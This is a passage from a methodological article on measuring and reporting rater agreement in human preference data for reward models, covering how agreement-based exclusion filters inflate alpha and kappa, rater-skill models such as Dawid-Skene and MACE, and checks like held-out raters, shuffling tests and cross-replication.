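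Filters that use real repeats would have a better basis, but they need a lot of data on each person. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per rater. Suppose a project uses 20 and keeps everyone who gives the same answer both times on at least 13. About 13% of raters who choose at random between two options will pass, and about 10% of raters who normally repeat their own answer 75% of the time will fail. Raters also contradict themselves more on close comparisons, so a fair test should give everyone repeats of similar difficulty.

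*The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* provides an older example of filtering by self-consistency. Its experiment compared pictures that the image generator DALL-E made from ordinary prompts with pictures it made from the same prompts with their words scrambled. From 60 people, the researchers dropped anyone whose probabilities for the two systems ever added up to more than 110% (the rule described earlier), as well as non-native English speakers and repeat participants. The remaining 29 people preferred the pictures from unscrambled prompts more strongly than the full group had.

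Ordinary prompts should produce better pictures, so the stronger preference after filtering suggests that the filter removed some confused raters. But the filter also favors confident raters. It excludes someone who answers 55% and 60% but keeps someone who answers 90% and 15%. The researchers note that the remaining raters' two answers added up to nearly 100%, but this is partly circular, because they had dropped the people whose answers added up to much more. In their other experiment, on short stories, 90 raters produced all five expected preferences without this filter.

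### What dissent does to a reward model

Random carelessness shrinks the score difference a reward model learns but doesn't reverse it. In the earlier example, where 70% of people prefer response A, the loss is lowest when A's score is 0.85 higher than B's. If one judgment in five is instead a coin flip, 66% of the judgments favor A, and the best difference falls to 0.66, so A still scores higher. If the developer drops everyone who preferred B, the loss keeps falling however large the difference becomes, so training pushes the model toward certainty that A is better, even though 30% of people prefer B.

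Carelessness does more damage when raters share a habit, such as always choosing the longer response, and agreement filters don't catch it.

Zhang and colleagues trained one kind of reward model on combined labels and another on every individual judgment. They tested both kinds on 500 held-out comparisons from each dataset, counting how often each model gave the higher score to the response a rater had chosen.

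| Training method | Test data | Combined labels | Every judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict which response a rater chose | MultiPref | 66.3% | 64.8% |
| Predict which response a rater chose | HelpSteer2 | 68.3% | 67.8% |
| Predict the helpfulness score | HelpSteer2 | 66.9% | 67.5% |

The differences are small and don't all point the same way, so there is little sign that dissent did much harm. This isn't a direct test of careless judgments, because no one knows how many of the dissenting raters were careless. The result is consistent with NVIDIA's own test of its HelpSteer2-Preference filters, where filtering raised the score on the full benchmark by at most about 1.5 points.

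Training on combined labels also made the models score responses too far apart when raters disagreed about them. When raters had strong preferences for opposite responses, the model that predicted helpfulness scores put the two responses 1.34 points apart, compared with 1.57 when raters largely agreed and 0.86 when most of them saw a tie. A language model trained on these scores would get nearly as much reward for giving the response the majority prefers on a divisive question as on a clear one.

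Zhang and colleagues therefore built a model that predicts each response's average reward and how much raters' opinions of it vary. They trained it to match the spread of the individual judgments. The model flags a comparison as divisive if the two responses' average rewards are close relative to the predicted variation.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a model identifies comparisons that divide raters. It is the probability that the model ranks a comparison that strongly divided raters as more divisive than one on which they agreed, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On MultiPref, an ordinary reward model trained on combined labels scored 0.458, and the new model scored 0.615, a gain of 0.16. Both predicted raters' preferred response with 66% accuracy. On HelpSteer2, a related model that predicts the probability of each helpfulness score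 reached 0.648, also a gain of 0.16, but its accuracy was about two points lower than that of the best ordinary model.

Given one divisive comparison and one that isn't, a model with an AUROC of 0.615 picks out the divisive one about 62% of the time. It is wrong too often to replace human judgments, but the gain shows that dissent contains information a model can learn. If dissent were pure noise, a model could predict where it occurs better than chance only by recognizing which comparisons are hard. A developer who discards dissent before training can't build such a model.

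### Who gets filtered out

There is little direct evidence about which people are removed by agreement filters. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), a survey of datasets on the quality of arguments, found three that excluded annotators who were inconsistent with the others. It also found that only eight of the datasets with crowd workers gave any information about their social backgrounds. Without that information, readers can't tell whether the excluded annotators came mostly from one country, language group or age group.

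*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) simulated 150 raters, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority group, with the two groups giving different answers on some items by design. As the share of these items grew, majority voting and four established statistical models of rater skill still recovered the majority's answers but lost more and more of the minority's.

A filter that ranks people by their agreement with others would penalize such a minority heavily. Suppose the groups differ on 30% of comparisons and almost everyone is careful. A majority rater will match another randomly chosen rater 94% of the time, and a minority rater only 76% of the time. A majority rater who answers at random on a quarter of the comparisons will still match 83% of the time, so the filter would exclude the careful minority rater first. The majority rater would have to answer at random on about 41% of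 comparisons to have a match rate as low as the minority rater's.

Real safety ratings contain differences between groups that could produce this effect. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) modeled how different demographic groups decide what is unsafe. Most groups had rules that marked some items unsafe when the majority had labeled them safe. The models could learn only rules that make an item look more unsafe, so they can't show which groups found the majority too strict.

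*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a literature review, says that high agreement scores require removing "divergent annotators or labels", and that the resulting consensus typically reflects a Western, white, male perspective. The first claim is too strong, because clearer instructions can also raise agreement. The second depends on who the raters are, because filtering for agreement keeps the views that are most common among them. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, the groups whose views were closest to the majority vote included women and Generation Z as well as white people and college graduates, because these were the largest groups among the raters.

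Demographics also don't reliably show whose views a filter has removed. In the PluriHarms data, men, liberals and more educated people tended to rate prompts as less harmful, and people who had experienced more toxicity online tended to rate them as more harmful. But personal traits, including psychological ones, explained only 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% when Li and colleagues allowed the traits to interact. Features of the prompts explained 27%. A developer could remove everyone with lenient views and still have nearly the same mix of ages, genders and politics. The developer can find out what a filter did by checking how the removed raters' answers differ from the remaining raters' answers on the same comparisons.

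### When exclusion is defensible, and what it costs

The best grounds for excluding a rater don't depend on other raters' opinions. Examples are wrong answers to questions with known answers and impossibly short working times. Frequent reversals of strong preferences, when a rater judges the same items again, can be another. These tests will sometimes exclude a careful rater by chance, but they don't penalize unusual tastes.

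Dropping judgments because they disagree with the majority makes sense mainly where there is a right answer and careful people seldom get it wrong. Even then, one rater may have noticed something the majority missed, such as a subtle bug in a program. A developer can estimate how often the dropped judgments were correct by giving an expert a random sample of the affected comparisons without showing how people voted. If the expert agrees with the dissenters in 30 of 100 cases, the filter is discarding many correct judgments. For matters of taste, an expert can't settle who was right, and the only comparable check is to ask the dissenters again.

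Real disagreement can be a reason to exclude a comparison. Zhang and colleagues found that AI judges in benchmarks pick a winner even where people are split. On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner in 74% of comparisons where raters diverged and 73% of those where they agreed. This can penalize a model for a reasonable policy, such as asking what an ambiguous request means. Zhang and colleagues used their own model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, and 42% of them involved a choice between complying and refusing. They recommend removing divisive prompts from tests of general ability, which makes the benchmark fairer but means it no longer measures how models handle contested requests.

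A developer may also want the preferences of only some people. To choose a filter for a business product, Kraus and Kroll surveyed only people from six countries who spoke fluent English and had a degree, because they wanted to match the product's users. They set these conditions before collecting answers, so readers know whose preferences the results describe. If a developer instead removes people because they disagree, the remaining people can be described only as people who agree with each other.

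In the memory study, people repeated their "slightly better" choices less reliably than their "much better" ones, so the researchers trained and tested their reward model only on "much better" choices. This left 291 of the 821 judgments that had passed quality checks. The model predicted 72.8% of them correctly, close to the 73.9% of "much better" choices that participants repeated after three days. The exclusion was defensible, but it removed every case in which the user had only a slight preference or none, so the 72.8% is weak evidence of how well the model would do on ordinary requests.

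## Combining raters instead of dropping them

A developer who distrusts single judgments can collect several on each comparison and combine them all into one label. The reward model then trains on the combined labels, so their reliability matters more for training than the reliability of a single judgment. Alpha and kappa usually measure the reliability of a single judgment, so they understate how well another group of the same number of raters would reproduce the combined labels.

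### The average of several judgments

Set the variance of a single rating to 1, and let r be the share that comes from the items, as in the intraclass correlation. Random errors account for the other 1 - r. Averaging k ratings leaves the item's effect unchanged and, if the errors are independent, divides their variance by k. The reliability of the average is therefore

r_k = r / (r + (1 - r) / k) = k r / (1 + (k - 1) r).

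The Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, gives the reliability of the mean of k judgments as kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the reliability of one judgment. If r is 0.46, the reliability is 1.38 / 1.92 = 0.72 for the mean of three judgments and 2.30 / 2.84 = 0.81 for the mean of five. Reaching 0.90 would take 11 raters.

For preference strength, r can be alpha with squared differences or the matching weighted kappa. The unfiltered kappa of 0.489 in HelpSteer2-Preference implies a reliability of about 0.74 for the mean of three ratings, so NVIDIA's labels were fairly reliable before it excluded anything. The formula is valid only with unfiltered agreement. Random ratings reach an alpha of 0.83 under the closest-three rule, which the formula would convert to a reliability of 0.94, even though averages from another group of random raters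 would be uncorrelated with these.

The formula also assumes that the raters are comparable. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) applies it to five AI judges, but treats the result as an upper bound because the judges come from different companies and aren't interchangeable. If raters confer, their errors are no longer independent and don't cancel. The formula treats a habit that all raters share, such as favoring long responses, as part of the item's effect rather than as error, so averaging more raters reproduces the habit more precisely instead of removing it.

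### Majority votes

The formula works less well for majority votes. The table compares two imaginary groups with the same alpha for one judgment. In group A, every rater has an 84% chance of picking the more popular response on every comparison. In group B, all raters agree on 46% of comparisons, and each rater chooses at random on the rest.

| Reliability of | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| One judgment | 0.46 | 0.46 |
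| Mean of three | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Majority of three | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Mean of five | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Majority of five | 0.88 | 0.46 |

When group B flips coins, adding raters moves the average vote closer to an even split, which correctly describes that comparison. Majority voting still produces a winner, but that winner is random whether three people vote or 101. Real comparisons vary in difficulty, so the gain from majority voting will usually fall between these extremes.

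*Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of three AI models that issue trading signals, points out that the correlation between pairs of voters doesn't determine how often the majority is right, because that also depends on how often all three are right at once. Each model was right about 60% of the time. With independent errors, the majority would have been right 64.9% of the time, but it was right only 59.9% of the time. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.96, which made their three votes equivalent to 1.03 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges was equivalent to about two independent ones. People probably vary more than AI models do, but voting also helps human raters less when they make the same mistakes.

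### Measuring the reliability of a combined label

A more general approach is to produce the combined labels twice and compare them. *k-Rater Reliability* (Wong and Paritosh, 2022) uses that name for the chance-corrected agreement between the repeated sets, where k is the number of raters per combined label. The measure works for averages, majority votes or any other way of combining judgments.

Wong and Paritosh tested how the reliability of average ratings changes with the number of ratings averaged. They used WordSim-353, a set of 353 word pairs that 13 people had rated for similarity. Researchers who use the set need only the average ratings. Wong and Paritosh gathered two new collections of ratings from crowd workers, each with 13 ratings per pair. They then drew k ratings per pair from each collection, averaged them and calculated alpha between the two sets of averages. Alpha was 0.574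 with one rating per pair and 0.940 with 13. The Spearman-Brown formula predicted this rise well from two ratings per pair.

Few projects can collect everything twice, so Wong and Paritosh also tried a bootstrap, which simulates a second collection by resampling each item's ratings with replacement. On one of the new collections, the bootstrap gave 0.943, close to the 0.940 from real replication. On the original ratings, it gave 0.953, compared with 0.950 from a formula based on the intraclass correlation.

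This bootstrap overestimates reliability when agreement is low. All the artificial collections reuse the same answers, so a chance majority in the original data reappears in each of them. If raters flip coins, the bootstrap gives a reliability of about 0.60 for the mean of three answers and 0.52 for the mean of 13, when the correct value is 0. Wong and Paritosh caution that the method works better with 20 or more ratings per item, but even then coin flips would score above 0.5. The bootstrap did well on WordSim-353 because those ratings were already fairly reliable. For preference data with three to five judgments per comparison, real replication or the Spearman-Brown formula is a better choice.

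Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting both the reliability of single ratings, to describe the labeling process, and the reliability of combined labels, to describe the data people use.

A majority vote can give a reliable label even when raters consistently disagree. In the earlier example, where 80% of people always prefer detailed answers and the rest always prefer short ones, alpha is 0.36 for a single judgment. For a majority vote, it is 0.78 with five raters and above 0.99 with 25, so another team of 25 would almost always produce the same label. One person in five would still disagree with that label every time. The average vote preserves this split, as do the individual judgments used to train distributional reward models.

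### Estimating each rater's errors

Majority voting counts a careless rater as much as a careful one. Statistical models of rater skill instead estimate how much to trust each rater, but few projects use them. Klie and colleagues reviewed 591 papers that introduced text datasets and found reports of combining labels with a probabilistic model for only three datasets.

The classic model comes from medicine, where several doctors may record different answers from the same patient. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates without knowing the true answers. For a choice between A and B, the procedure is as follows:

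1. Guess the probability that A is the true answer to each comparison, for instance from the share of votes for A.
2. Treat those probabilities as correct, and estimate how often each rater answers A or B when the truth is A, and how often when it is B. Also estimate how common each true answer is.
3. Recalculate the probabilities from these rates. The probability that the truth is t is proportional to how common t is, multiplied by each rater's probability of giving the answer they gave if the truth were t.
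4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers settle.

Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example of the third step. Two raters answer 1 and a third answers 2. If the truth were 1, the probabilities of these three answers would be 0.75, 0.65 and 0.1. If it were 2, they would be 0.4, 0.3 and 0.8. Answer 1 is true for 20% of items in general, so the two products are

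0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975 and 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768.

The probability of answer 1 is therefore only 11%, although most raters chose it. It is this low in large part because answer 1 is rare. With shuffled responses, where both answers are about equally common, the probability would be 34%, so the other answer would still be more likely.

Passonneau and Carpenter also used the model to label the meanings of 45 English words in sentences. Trained annotators had an alpha below 0.50 for 20 of these words. The researchers then collected up to 25 labels per sentence from crowd workers. For 42 of the words, the model gave its chosen label a probability above 99% on 80% of the sentences. For the verb "ask", alpha among the trained annotators was 0.20, but the model's probability was above 99% on 83% of the sentences.

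Many weak judgments can thus support a confident label. But the 99% may be too high, because the model assumes that raters err independently given the true answer. If a sentence misleads many people in the same way, the model counts each mistake as separate evidence.

*Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) introduced MACE, which makes the simpler assumption that on each item, a rater either tries and gives the correct answer, or guesses. Guesses follow the rater's own habit, such as always choosing the first option, and don't depend on the correct answer. MACE estimates how often each rater tries, how they guess, and the most likely correct answers.

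Hovy and colleagues tested MACE on three language tasks for which experts had supplied the answers. Its estimates of raters' trustworthiness correlated at 0.90 or 0.91 with their actual accuracy, compared with 0.73 to 0.81 for a rater's average percent agreement with the others. The combined labels improved less. Their accuracy rose from 90% under majority voting to 93% on one task and from 93% to 94% on another, and stayed at 99% on the third.

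### Weights that come from agreement

These tasks had right answers, and most raters usually found them. On matters of taste, both models treat a minority view as a lack of skill. In the earlier example, eight of the ten people always prefer detailed answers and two always prefer short ones. MACE would estimate that the two were guessing and give their answers almost no weight. Dawid and Skene's model would estimate that they were wrong every time and count their vote for a short answer as evidence that the detailed one was better.

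The votes alone don't show that the eight raters are right, because Dawid and Skene's model fits these data equally well if the two are always correct and the eight always wrong. The procedure produces the eight raters' answer because it starts from the vote shares. Passonneau and Carpenter acknowledge that the model can't distinguish correct answers from false ones if too many raters deliberately answer wrongly.

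Ivey and colleagues measured how well such models estimate raters' competence when groups really differ. In their simulations, MACE's estimates had an average correlation of 0.58 with the raters' true competence. Their own model, which infers a separate true label for each group, reached 0.81. They warn that a developer using the older models could mistake good raters who differ systematically for bad ones. The simulated raters behaved according to the new model's assumptions, so its advantage may be smaller on real data. To use it, developers also have to know which group each rater belongs to.

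Giving a rater a weight near zero has almost the same effect as excluding them, although Hovy and colleagues present weighting as an alternative to dropping raters that loses no information. If a developer used MACE's weights to measure agreement among the ten people, agreement would be close to 100%, as it is after excluding the two.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) use such weights in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. They estimate each rater's reliability by applying Dawid and Skene's model to MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They then weight the votes by reliability and score each comparison from 0 for an even split to 1 for unanimity. With equal weights, a vote of two to one scores 0.08. If the dissenter's reliability is 0.4 and the others' is 0.7, it scores 0.24. Raters who often disagree with the rest get lower reliability estimates, so their dissent reduces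 the score less.

Huang and colleagues use the scores to decide how much each comparison should count in training, a use that doesn't require the scores to measure reliability. With MultiPref as the training data, the full method raised one model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, from 43.7% to 46.6% but lowered another's from 78.2% to 77.1%. The method also drops comparisons it classifies as ties, which made up 29% of MultiPref, compared with 12% under simple voting.

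Huang and colleagues' reliability estimates for HelpSteer2 are doubtful. The public data don't identify the raters, so they treated each position in the list of ratings as one person. This gave them six "annotators", though the project had about 1,000. They argue that the positions still capture real differences in rating behavior. But NVIDIA collected fourth and fifth ratings mainly where the first three disagreed. If the list follows the order of collection, the fourth and fifth positions differ from the others partly because they cover harder responses.

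A developer can avoid the circularity by basing the weights on something other than agreement, such as questions with known answers, or by testing the combined labels on separate people.

### Comparing two separate groups

Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2018) took the second approach in *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*. They needed to know which side of a debate readers' comments on the *New York Times* website supported. They collected 18 judgments on each of 98 comments and split them into the first nine and the last nine to arrive. They ran MACE on each group and calculated Cohen's kappa between the two sets of combined labels. They also drew smaller random samples from each group to see how kappa changed with one to nine workers per label.

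They settled on five workers and a MACE threshold of 0.95, which keeps roughly the 95% of comments for which the model's confidence in the label is highest. Kappa for this setting was 0.58, measured on labels that combine five workers' judgments rather than on one person's judgment.

The design is sound because no judgment contributes to both labels on a comment. MACE may favor workers who agreed by chance in one group, but that chance agreement doesn't carry over to the other group. Raters who answered at random would get a kappa of about 0, even if the developer kept only the closest three of five judgments within each group.

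The 0.58 is less certain, because with 98 comments the sampling error is probably around 0.15 either way. Habernal and colleagues chose the threshold after seeing how it affected kappa, which may have raised the figure slightly. The threshold also removes the least certain comments. A stricter version would fix the settings in advance and assign each worker to one group for the whole task, since dividing judgments by arrival time could put the same person in different groups on different comments.

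For preference data, a developer could have two groups of five raters judge a random sample of 300 comparisons and collect only five judgments on each remaining comparison. The sample would take 3,000 judgments. Agreement between the two groups' combined labels would show how well five new raters from the same population would reproduce those labels. It would not reveal a minority view, because the same majority would probably determine the label in both groups.

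## How to measure and report agreement after exclusions

Alpha can rise after an exclusion because of better judgments, a narrower set of people or comparisons, or luck, and developers can't tell which from one figure alone. Several checks can help, but each corrects a different error, so they usually need more than one.

### Fixing the rule first

The easiest check is to write down every exclusion rule, with its cut-offs, before calculating any agreement. This stops a developer from trying several rules and reporting the one that gives the highest agreement. Suppose two raters judge 200 comparisons with an alpha of 0.46, and the developer tries ten rules that each drop half of the comparisons, chosen without regard to agreement or to the other rules. The ten alphas will differ by chance, and the highest will average about 0.56. With 2,000 comparisons, it would average about 0.49. If the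 developer needs data to choose a cut-off, they can use a pilot whose judgments don't count toward the final figure.

*Play Favorites* (2025), a study of whether AI judges favor their own outputs, excluded raters by a rule that didn't depend on agreement. The researchers altered some responses so that they deserved low scores in particular respects, and used them as attention checks. They removed any rater who repeatedly failed these checks and had other raters redo that person's work, so no responses were lost. They then calculated agreement on the entire dataset. All three raters gave the same answer 81% of the time.

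A circular exclusion rule is unsafe even when it is fixed in advance, as the coin flips showed. Even a rule that ignores agreement can change which comparisons the agreement figure describes. In *PADMÉ* (2026), a project on preference data for testing AI evaluators, three people judged 150 pairs and rated their own confidence. Alpha was 0.545 on the 41 pairs where all three felt certain and 0.270 on the other 109. A developer who planned from the start to keep only the "certain" pairs could honestly report 0.545, but that figure would describe only 27% of the pairs.

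### Holding judgments out

To remove the effect of luck, a developer has to measure agreement on judgments that were not used to decide what to exclude. How to do this depends on whether the rule excludes raters or items.

A developer who excludes raters randomly splits the comparisons into two parts, uses one part to decide whom to exclude, and measures agreement among the remaining raters on the other. The developer can then swap the parts, repeat the process, and average the two results. Because the two rounds may exclude different people, the average describes the selection procedure rather than one fixed group of raters.

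Judgments of the same material must stay on the same side of the split, which is easy to get wrong with public data. Khorasani and colleagues trained on 36,299 comparisons from HelpSteer3 but counted only 22,756 different prompts, nearly all with a single distinct pair of responses. Many of the comparisons must therefore be repeats. Splitting them row by row would put copies of some judgments used for selection into the held-out set.

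If the rule excludes comparisons, agreement should be measured with different raters from those used to select the comparisons. Suppose three raters judge every comparison and the developer drops those on which they disagree. Two more raters, assigned at random beforehand, judge the same comparisons, but their answers don't affect which ones are dropped. The table shows the results for raters who flip coins and for the two imaginary groups used earlier to test majority votes. Raters in group A each pick the more popular response 84% of the time, and those in group B agree on 46% of comparisons and guess on the rest.

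| | Group A | Group B | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha before exclusion | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0 |
| Comparisons left | 60% | 60% | 25% |
| Alpha among the three selecting raters | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Alpha between the two held-out raters | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0 |

The results for groups A and B differ only in the last row. In group B, the filter kept the comparisons that people really agree about. In group A, all comparisons were equally hard, so the filter kept those on which raters agreed by chance, and new raters agree no better than before. The filter may still be useful for training in group A, because the label matches the more popular response on 99% of the remaining comparisons, whereas a majority vote of three raters would match it on 93% of all comparisons.

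When a developer drops single judgments, all the comparisons remain, so a sixth rater's judgments can be checked against the three kept out of five. In group A, alpha among the kept judgments is 1, but their chance-corrected agreement with the sixth rater is about 0.64. If the raters flip coins, agreement with the sixth rater is 0. The 0.64 is higher than the 0.46 between two ordinary raters because the kept judgments amount to a majority vote.

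The held-out raters must be chosen at random. The fourth and fifth ratings in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 would not qualify, because NVIDIA collected them mainly where the first three disagreed. For HelpSteer3, NVIDIA lists individual preferences from at most three annotators per comparison, so outsiders can't use the discarded preferences as held-out ratings either.

New judgments can cover just a sample of the dataset. Two extra judgments on each of 500 remaining comparisons, or 1,000 in total, would be enough to estimate an alpha of 0.46 to within about 0.08.

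*PADMÉ* used a different kind of separation, in which "filter judges" decided which pairs to drop and the researchers then checked how the human annotators had voted. The filter raised agreement among the annotators, and this increase wasn't built into the selection because their votes didn't determine which pairs stayed. The filter also didn't select for pairs the annotators felt more certain about, and their average confidence on the filtered pairs was still only 1.51 out of 2.

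Measuring agreement on judgments that weren't used to decide the exclusions keeps chance from inflating the result. However, the result still omits the opinions of people the developer excluded, such as the two in ten who prefer short answers.

### The held-out audit of HelpSteer3

Khorasani and colleagues took several of these precautions when they tested whether strong preferences in HelpSteer3 are more reproducible. They removed duplicate records and split the rest by prompt, using 80% for training and 10% for development, and setting aside the last 10% without analyzing it. They also fixed their categories and criteria for success in advance.

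They then checked each withheld judgment against the others on the same comparison, but only when the others all favored the same response. The table shows the results for the development part.

| Average strength of the other judgments | Withheld judgments | Same direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

The difference between the top and bottom rows is 3.65 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 2.98 to 4.32 from resampling whole prompts. In the training part, which had 57,566 withheld judgments, the difference was 4.20 points.

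The contrasting 100% agreement at every strength was almost inevitable, because it was calculated from the same judgments that produced the combined label. After NVIDIA's filter, three raters who split on direction always average to a tie. The calculation excludes ties, so every remaining comparison is unanimous.

The held-out percentages also apply only where the remaining raters agree on direction. If two raters prefer one response and a third prefers the other, the audit can use the third rater's judgment but not either of the other two, because withholding one of those leaves a split. This condition raises agreement even in unfiltered data. In group A, two raters match 73% of the time, but when two raters agree, a third matches them 82% of the time, because two raters who agree are more likely to have picked the popular response. Khorasani and colleagues state the condition clearly and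 warn that their 100% rates don't imply universal agreement in HelpSteer3.

As explained earlier, the two 100% rates in the table follow from NVIDIA's filter. The audit's shuffling test didn't reveal this because it used data that had already passed the filter. Khorasani and colleagues shuffled the strengths among comparisons of the same type 10,000 times, and no shuffle produced as high a correlation with agreement as the real data. But random ratings put through the same filter would also show more agreement at higher strengths, so a large enough set of them would pass this test too. Testing the filter itself would require shuffling the raw judgments before filtering them.

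### Shuffling the judgments before the filter

A developer who has the raw judgments can find out what the filter does to data with no real agreement:

1. Keep each rater's answers, but shuffle which of that rater's comparisons each answer belongs to.
2. Apply every exclusion rule, in the original order and with the original cut-offs.
3. Record alpha and the retention rate.
4. Repeat this about 1,000 times and average the results.

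The average alpha is the filter's true zero point. It depends on how raters use the scale, so a developer can't look it up. The table shows the zero point for three raters under the HelpSteer rule for preference strength, which drops comparisons whose ratings are widely spread.

| How often raters give each strength | Comparisons left | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| 60% slight, 30% medium, 10% strong | 41% | 0.61 |
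| Equally often | 28% | 0.83 |
| 10% slight, 30% medium, 60% strong | 25% | 0.93 |

The same rule can therefore give random ratings an alpha of 0.61 or 0.93. In HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues found more labels near the middle of the scale in the multilingual part than in the others. If the raw ratings followed the same pattern, random ratings would score lower after filtering in the multilingual part, so that part's lower kappa isn't good evidence that its raters were less consistent.

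The simulation has to include any rule for collecting extra judgments. If a project asked for two more ratings whenever the first three disagreed, shuffled data will trigger that rule more often than the real data did. The developer can draw the extra ratings this requires at random from all those collected. If the dataset mixes very different tasks, shuffling within each task is also better, because otherwise a difference between tasks could look like agreement about particular comparisons.

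The zero point shows whether a filtered figure is evidence of anything, but it doesn't give a corrected figure. Rescaling alpha so that the new zero becomes 0 and perfect agreement stays at 1 can understate the true value, because selection inflates low agreement much more than high agreement. In the earlier example, pairs of raters each judge 20 comparisons, and the developer keeps only batches with at least 14 matches. After this filter, coin flippers reach an alpha of about 0.45, and raters with a true alpha of 0.46 reach 0.56. Rescaling would turn that 0.56 into (0.56 - 0.45) / (1 - 0.45) = 0.20, less than half the true value.

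In this example, the retention rate is more informative than alpha. The filter keeps 72% of the real raters' batches but only 6% of the coin flippers'.

### Repeating the exclusions in the bootstrap

An ordinary bootstrap on filtered data leaves out the uncertainty that the exclusions add. To include it, the developer resamples the comparisons with all their raw judgments, reapplies the exclusion rules, and then calculates alpha.

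Suppose the rule is to drop the rater who disagrees most with the others. In the six comparisons used earlier to calculate alpha, that is rater 3, so an ordinary bootstrap would exclude rater 3 every time. But rater 3 contradicts the others only on comparisons 2 and 5, and about 9% of resamples contain neither. When the rule is reapplied to those resamples, it can't single out rater 3, and if comparison 4 is present it drops rater 1 or rater 2 instead.

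Repeating the selection on resampled comparisons doesn't remove the bias, because the resamples reuse judgments that agreed by chance. Among ten raters who flip coins on 50 comparisons, the best pair's alpha averages 0.31. If the developer resamples the 50 comparisons and picks the best pair again each time, the average rises to about 0.44, because chance in both the original judgments and the resampling now inflates the best pair's alpha. Subtracting the difference of 0.13 from the first figure, as some analysts would, gives 0.18, which is still well above the true value of 0.

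When the rule keeps the closest judgments within each comparison, reapplying it in each resample changes nothing, because a resampled comparison has the same five judgments and the rule keeps the same three. If the judgments are coin flips, every resample has an alpha of 1, and the 95% interval runs from 1 to 1.

For rules that exclude raters, a small change to the procedure also corrects for luck in the selection. A resample of many comparisons leaves out about 37% of them. The developer can choose raters using the resample and measure their agreement on the left-out comparisons, which play no part in that round's selection. For rules that choose judgments or comparisons, the developer still needs held-out raters.

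### Trying other rules, and leaving out each rater

Even a well-founded exclusion rule contains arbitrary choices. A developer who drops answers given in under ten seconds could just as reasonably have chosen five or 20. Reporting alpha for all three cut-offs shows whether the result depends on that choice. If alpha is 0.41, 0.43 and 0.44 at five, ten and 20 seconds, the cut-off hardly matters. If it is 0.30, 0.43 and 0.61, a reader should want to know what kind of judgments are dropped when the cut-off rises from ten to 20 seconds.

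Similar results under several exclusion rules aren't reassuring if the rules share a flaw. For example, keeping the closest two of three judgments and keeping the closest three of five both produce an alpha of 1 even when raters choose randomly between two options. At least one of the alternative rules should therefore choose exclusions without using agreement, and one should exclude nothing.

For rules that remove raters, Fleisig and colleagues applied each filter with more and more raters removed and compared the results with those from removing raters at random. Random removal shows how much a result changes just because fewer people remain. It can't replace the shuffling test, because even if all the raters were flipping coins, the two who agreed most would agree more than two picked at random.

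Recalculating alpha without each rater in turn can reveal a group with a different taste. Among the ten people who compare short and detailed answers, alpha is 0.29. Removing any one of the eight who prefer detailed answers lowers it to 0.22, but removing either of the other two raises it to 0.56. Two careless raters could also stand out this way. To tell the difference, the developer can calculate agreement between the two. These two agree every time, whereas careless raters who answer at random would agree only by chance.

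Developers rarely report agreement among the raters they excluded, though they already have the data. This measure is most reliable when those raters judged many of the same comparisons. High agreement means that they had something in common, which could be a real preference or a bad habit, such as always choosing the first response. Checking how often each rater chose the first response would show whether they had that habit.

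### Comparing separate pools of raters

All these checks use raters from one source. If a company hires only graduates from one city, held-out graduates from the same city can't show whether anyone else would agree with them. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, propose having a second pool of raters judge the same items and measuring agreement between the pools. Their coefficient, cross-kappa, is

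κ_x = 1 - d_o / d_e,

where every pair of judgments takes one from each pool. Observed disagreement, d_o, is the average disagreement between such pairs on the same item. Expected disagreement, d_e, is the average over all such pairs, whichever items they come from. With one judgment per item in each pool and named categories, cross-kappa is the same as Cohen's kappa.

If raters disagree a lot within each pool, cross-kappa will be low even if the pools are alike. Wong and colleagues therefore also report a normalized version,

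normalized κ_x = κ_x / √(κ_X × κ_Y),

where κ_X and κ_Y are agreement within the two pools. It roughly estimates how strongly the pools' average ratings would correlate if each item had unlimited raters.

The method was tested on four million judgments of facial expressions in videos, from raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur. The videos and instructions were the same in all three cities.

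| Expression | Pools | Agreement within each pool | Cross-kappa | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.51, 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Awe | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contentment | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.45, 0.64 | -0.03 | -0.06 |
| Contemplation | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.05, 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

Raters in Mexico City and Budapest agreed about sadness almost as well across the two cities as within them. For contentment, raters in Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur agreed reasonably well with people in their own city, but not at all with those in the other. Data from only one of those cities would not have shown this. Bootstrapping over the videos would not have shown it either, because the raters stay the same in every resample.

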